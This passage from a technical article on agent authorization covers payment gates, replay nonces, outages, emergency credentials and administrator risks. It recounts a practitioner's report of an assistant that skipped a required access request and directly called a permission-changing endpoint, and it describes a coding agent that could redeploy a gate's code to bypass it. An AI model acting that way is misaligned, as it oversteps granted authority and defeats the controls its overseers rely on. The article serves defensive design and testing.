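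A firm can also use several gates in sequence, as Surapani and colleagues recommend. An early gate rejects calls that don't fit the task, and the target system confirms the final operation. Only the last gate should mark the nonce as used. If the early gate marked it in a shared store, the target system would refuse the legitimate payment as a replay.

### One agent that went straight to the endpoint

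An agent may take an alternate path even when there is no attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing a company assistant that could file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the required request and called the endpoint that changes permissions. This is one practitioner's report, and it doesn't give the model's name, the number of runs or the outcome of the call, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

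Vuppala's remedy is to have the application refuse the call. The agent's connection can only look up who has access. A separate service holds the credential for changing access, and it takes the account, dashboard and access level from the approved record, not from the agent. If the usual approver is away, the agent can offer a backup approver named in the policy. For the $500 transfer, the agent's bank connection would only let it read the balance, and a separate payment service would pay only from approved records.

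Vuppala also proposes a test that works for any of the firm's alternate paths. The tester gives the agent a properly signed-in user and an urgent reason, then lets it try the direct call. The application should refuse the call and leave the user's permissions unchanged. For a payment, the tester would also check the account balance, and would repeat the test for the browser, the job, the second agent and the database.

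### Target systems that can't check a token

Many services can't check an approval token. For example, an older bank interface may accept an API key, an amount and a payee but have no field for the user's signature.

Zhou and Zhang give a condition that shows what the firm loses:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) stands for the credentials and rules that implement the policy, and E for the effects they allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms. The condition requires that the credentials and rules allow nothing that the policy doesn't permit.

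In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains one $500 transfer to the supplier. If the bank's key permits any payment up to $10,000, the left side contains many other transfers and the condition fails. The bank can then validate the key correctly and still pay the wrong person. Zhou and Zhang note that software can check the condition if the policy and the effects use a suitably simple language, the translation leaves out no possible effect, and nothing can go around the controls, which means the check presupposes closure.

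For an older service, the practical substitute is a gateway that holds the only key. If the bank also accepts that key only from the gateway's network address, an intruder who copies the key to another computer can't use it. The firm then has a gate close to the bank, but the gate is still middleware in EMILIA's terms, because whoever controls the gateway can pay without an approval.

### Outages and emergency payments

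A gate at the target system can block legitimate payments when a service it depends on is unavailable. Suppose it depends on a consumption store, a policy service, a revocation service and a directory of approvers, each available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all four are available at once about 99.6% of the time. Payments would then stop for about 35 hours a year, compared with less than nine if the gate depended on only one of them.

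*Faramesh* requires the gate to refuse or postpone any action it can't evaluate. OAP also refuses by default, but it lets operators allow calls during an outage while they develop or migrate a system, and it logs that choice. This setting adds an arrow to the graph that exists only while the authorization service is down, so an attacker who can overload the service can open that path at will. Postponing the payment is safer, although the user has to approve it again if the token expires in the meantime.

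Some payments can't wait, so a firm may keep an emergency credential that works without the gate. This is a deliberate alternate path, and it can cause a double payment even when everyone acts honestly:

1. At 12:00 the user approves the $500 transfer, with a token that expires at 12:10.
2. At 12:02 the gate fails before it has processed the token.
3. At 12:05 the treasurer pays the supplier with the emergency credential.
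4. At 12:08 the gate recovers. The agent presents the token, whose nonce is still unused, and the bank pays another $500.

To prevent this, the treasurer has to cancel the pending approval, or somebody has to record the emergency payment in the consumption store before the gate reopens. Sending both payments under the same idempotency key would also work if the bank honours the key. The firm should keep the emergency credential where no agent can read it, require two people to use it, and replace it after use. A backup approver, as in Vuppala's design, makes the credential less necessary because a manager's absence is then not an emergency.

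In the opposite emergency, the firm has to stop an agent at once. Turning off the agent's payment tool leaves its other paths open. The guidance that Help Net Security describes calls for revoking credentials and sessions, blocking outgoing connections, disabling tools and restricting data together. The firm's graph lists what to cut. Payments already sent to the bank may still go through.

### Administrators

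Even EMILIA's strongest class does not cover whoever controls the target system. A database administrator at the firm could add a row to the table of approved transfers, change an approver's public key or turn off the check. *Faramesh* excludes privileged human operators from its trusted components, but somebody still has to administer the machines that run its gate.

The firm can require a second person to approve changes to the gate and can send the gate's logs to a system that the administrator doesn't control. If the payment software also verifies the user's signature on each row, an administrator can't forge an approval by editing the table alone, but can still forge one if they can also replace the software or the list of trusted keys.

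These rights matter more when an agent does administrative work. A coding agent that can deploy software may be able to install a new version of the gate, which gives it this path:

```
agent → deployment tool → gate's code → transfer
```

Deleting the gate from the graph removes both this path and the legitimate one, so the firm can find this path only by testing whether the agent can access what the gate relies on. The firm has to make sure that agent's deployment rights don't cover the gate's code, keys and data, or require a person to review each change before it takes effect.
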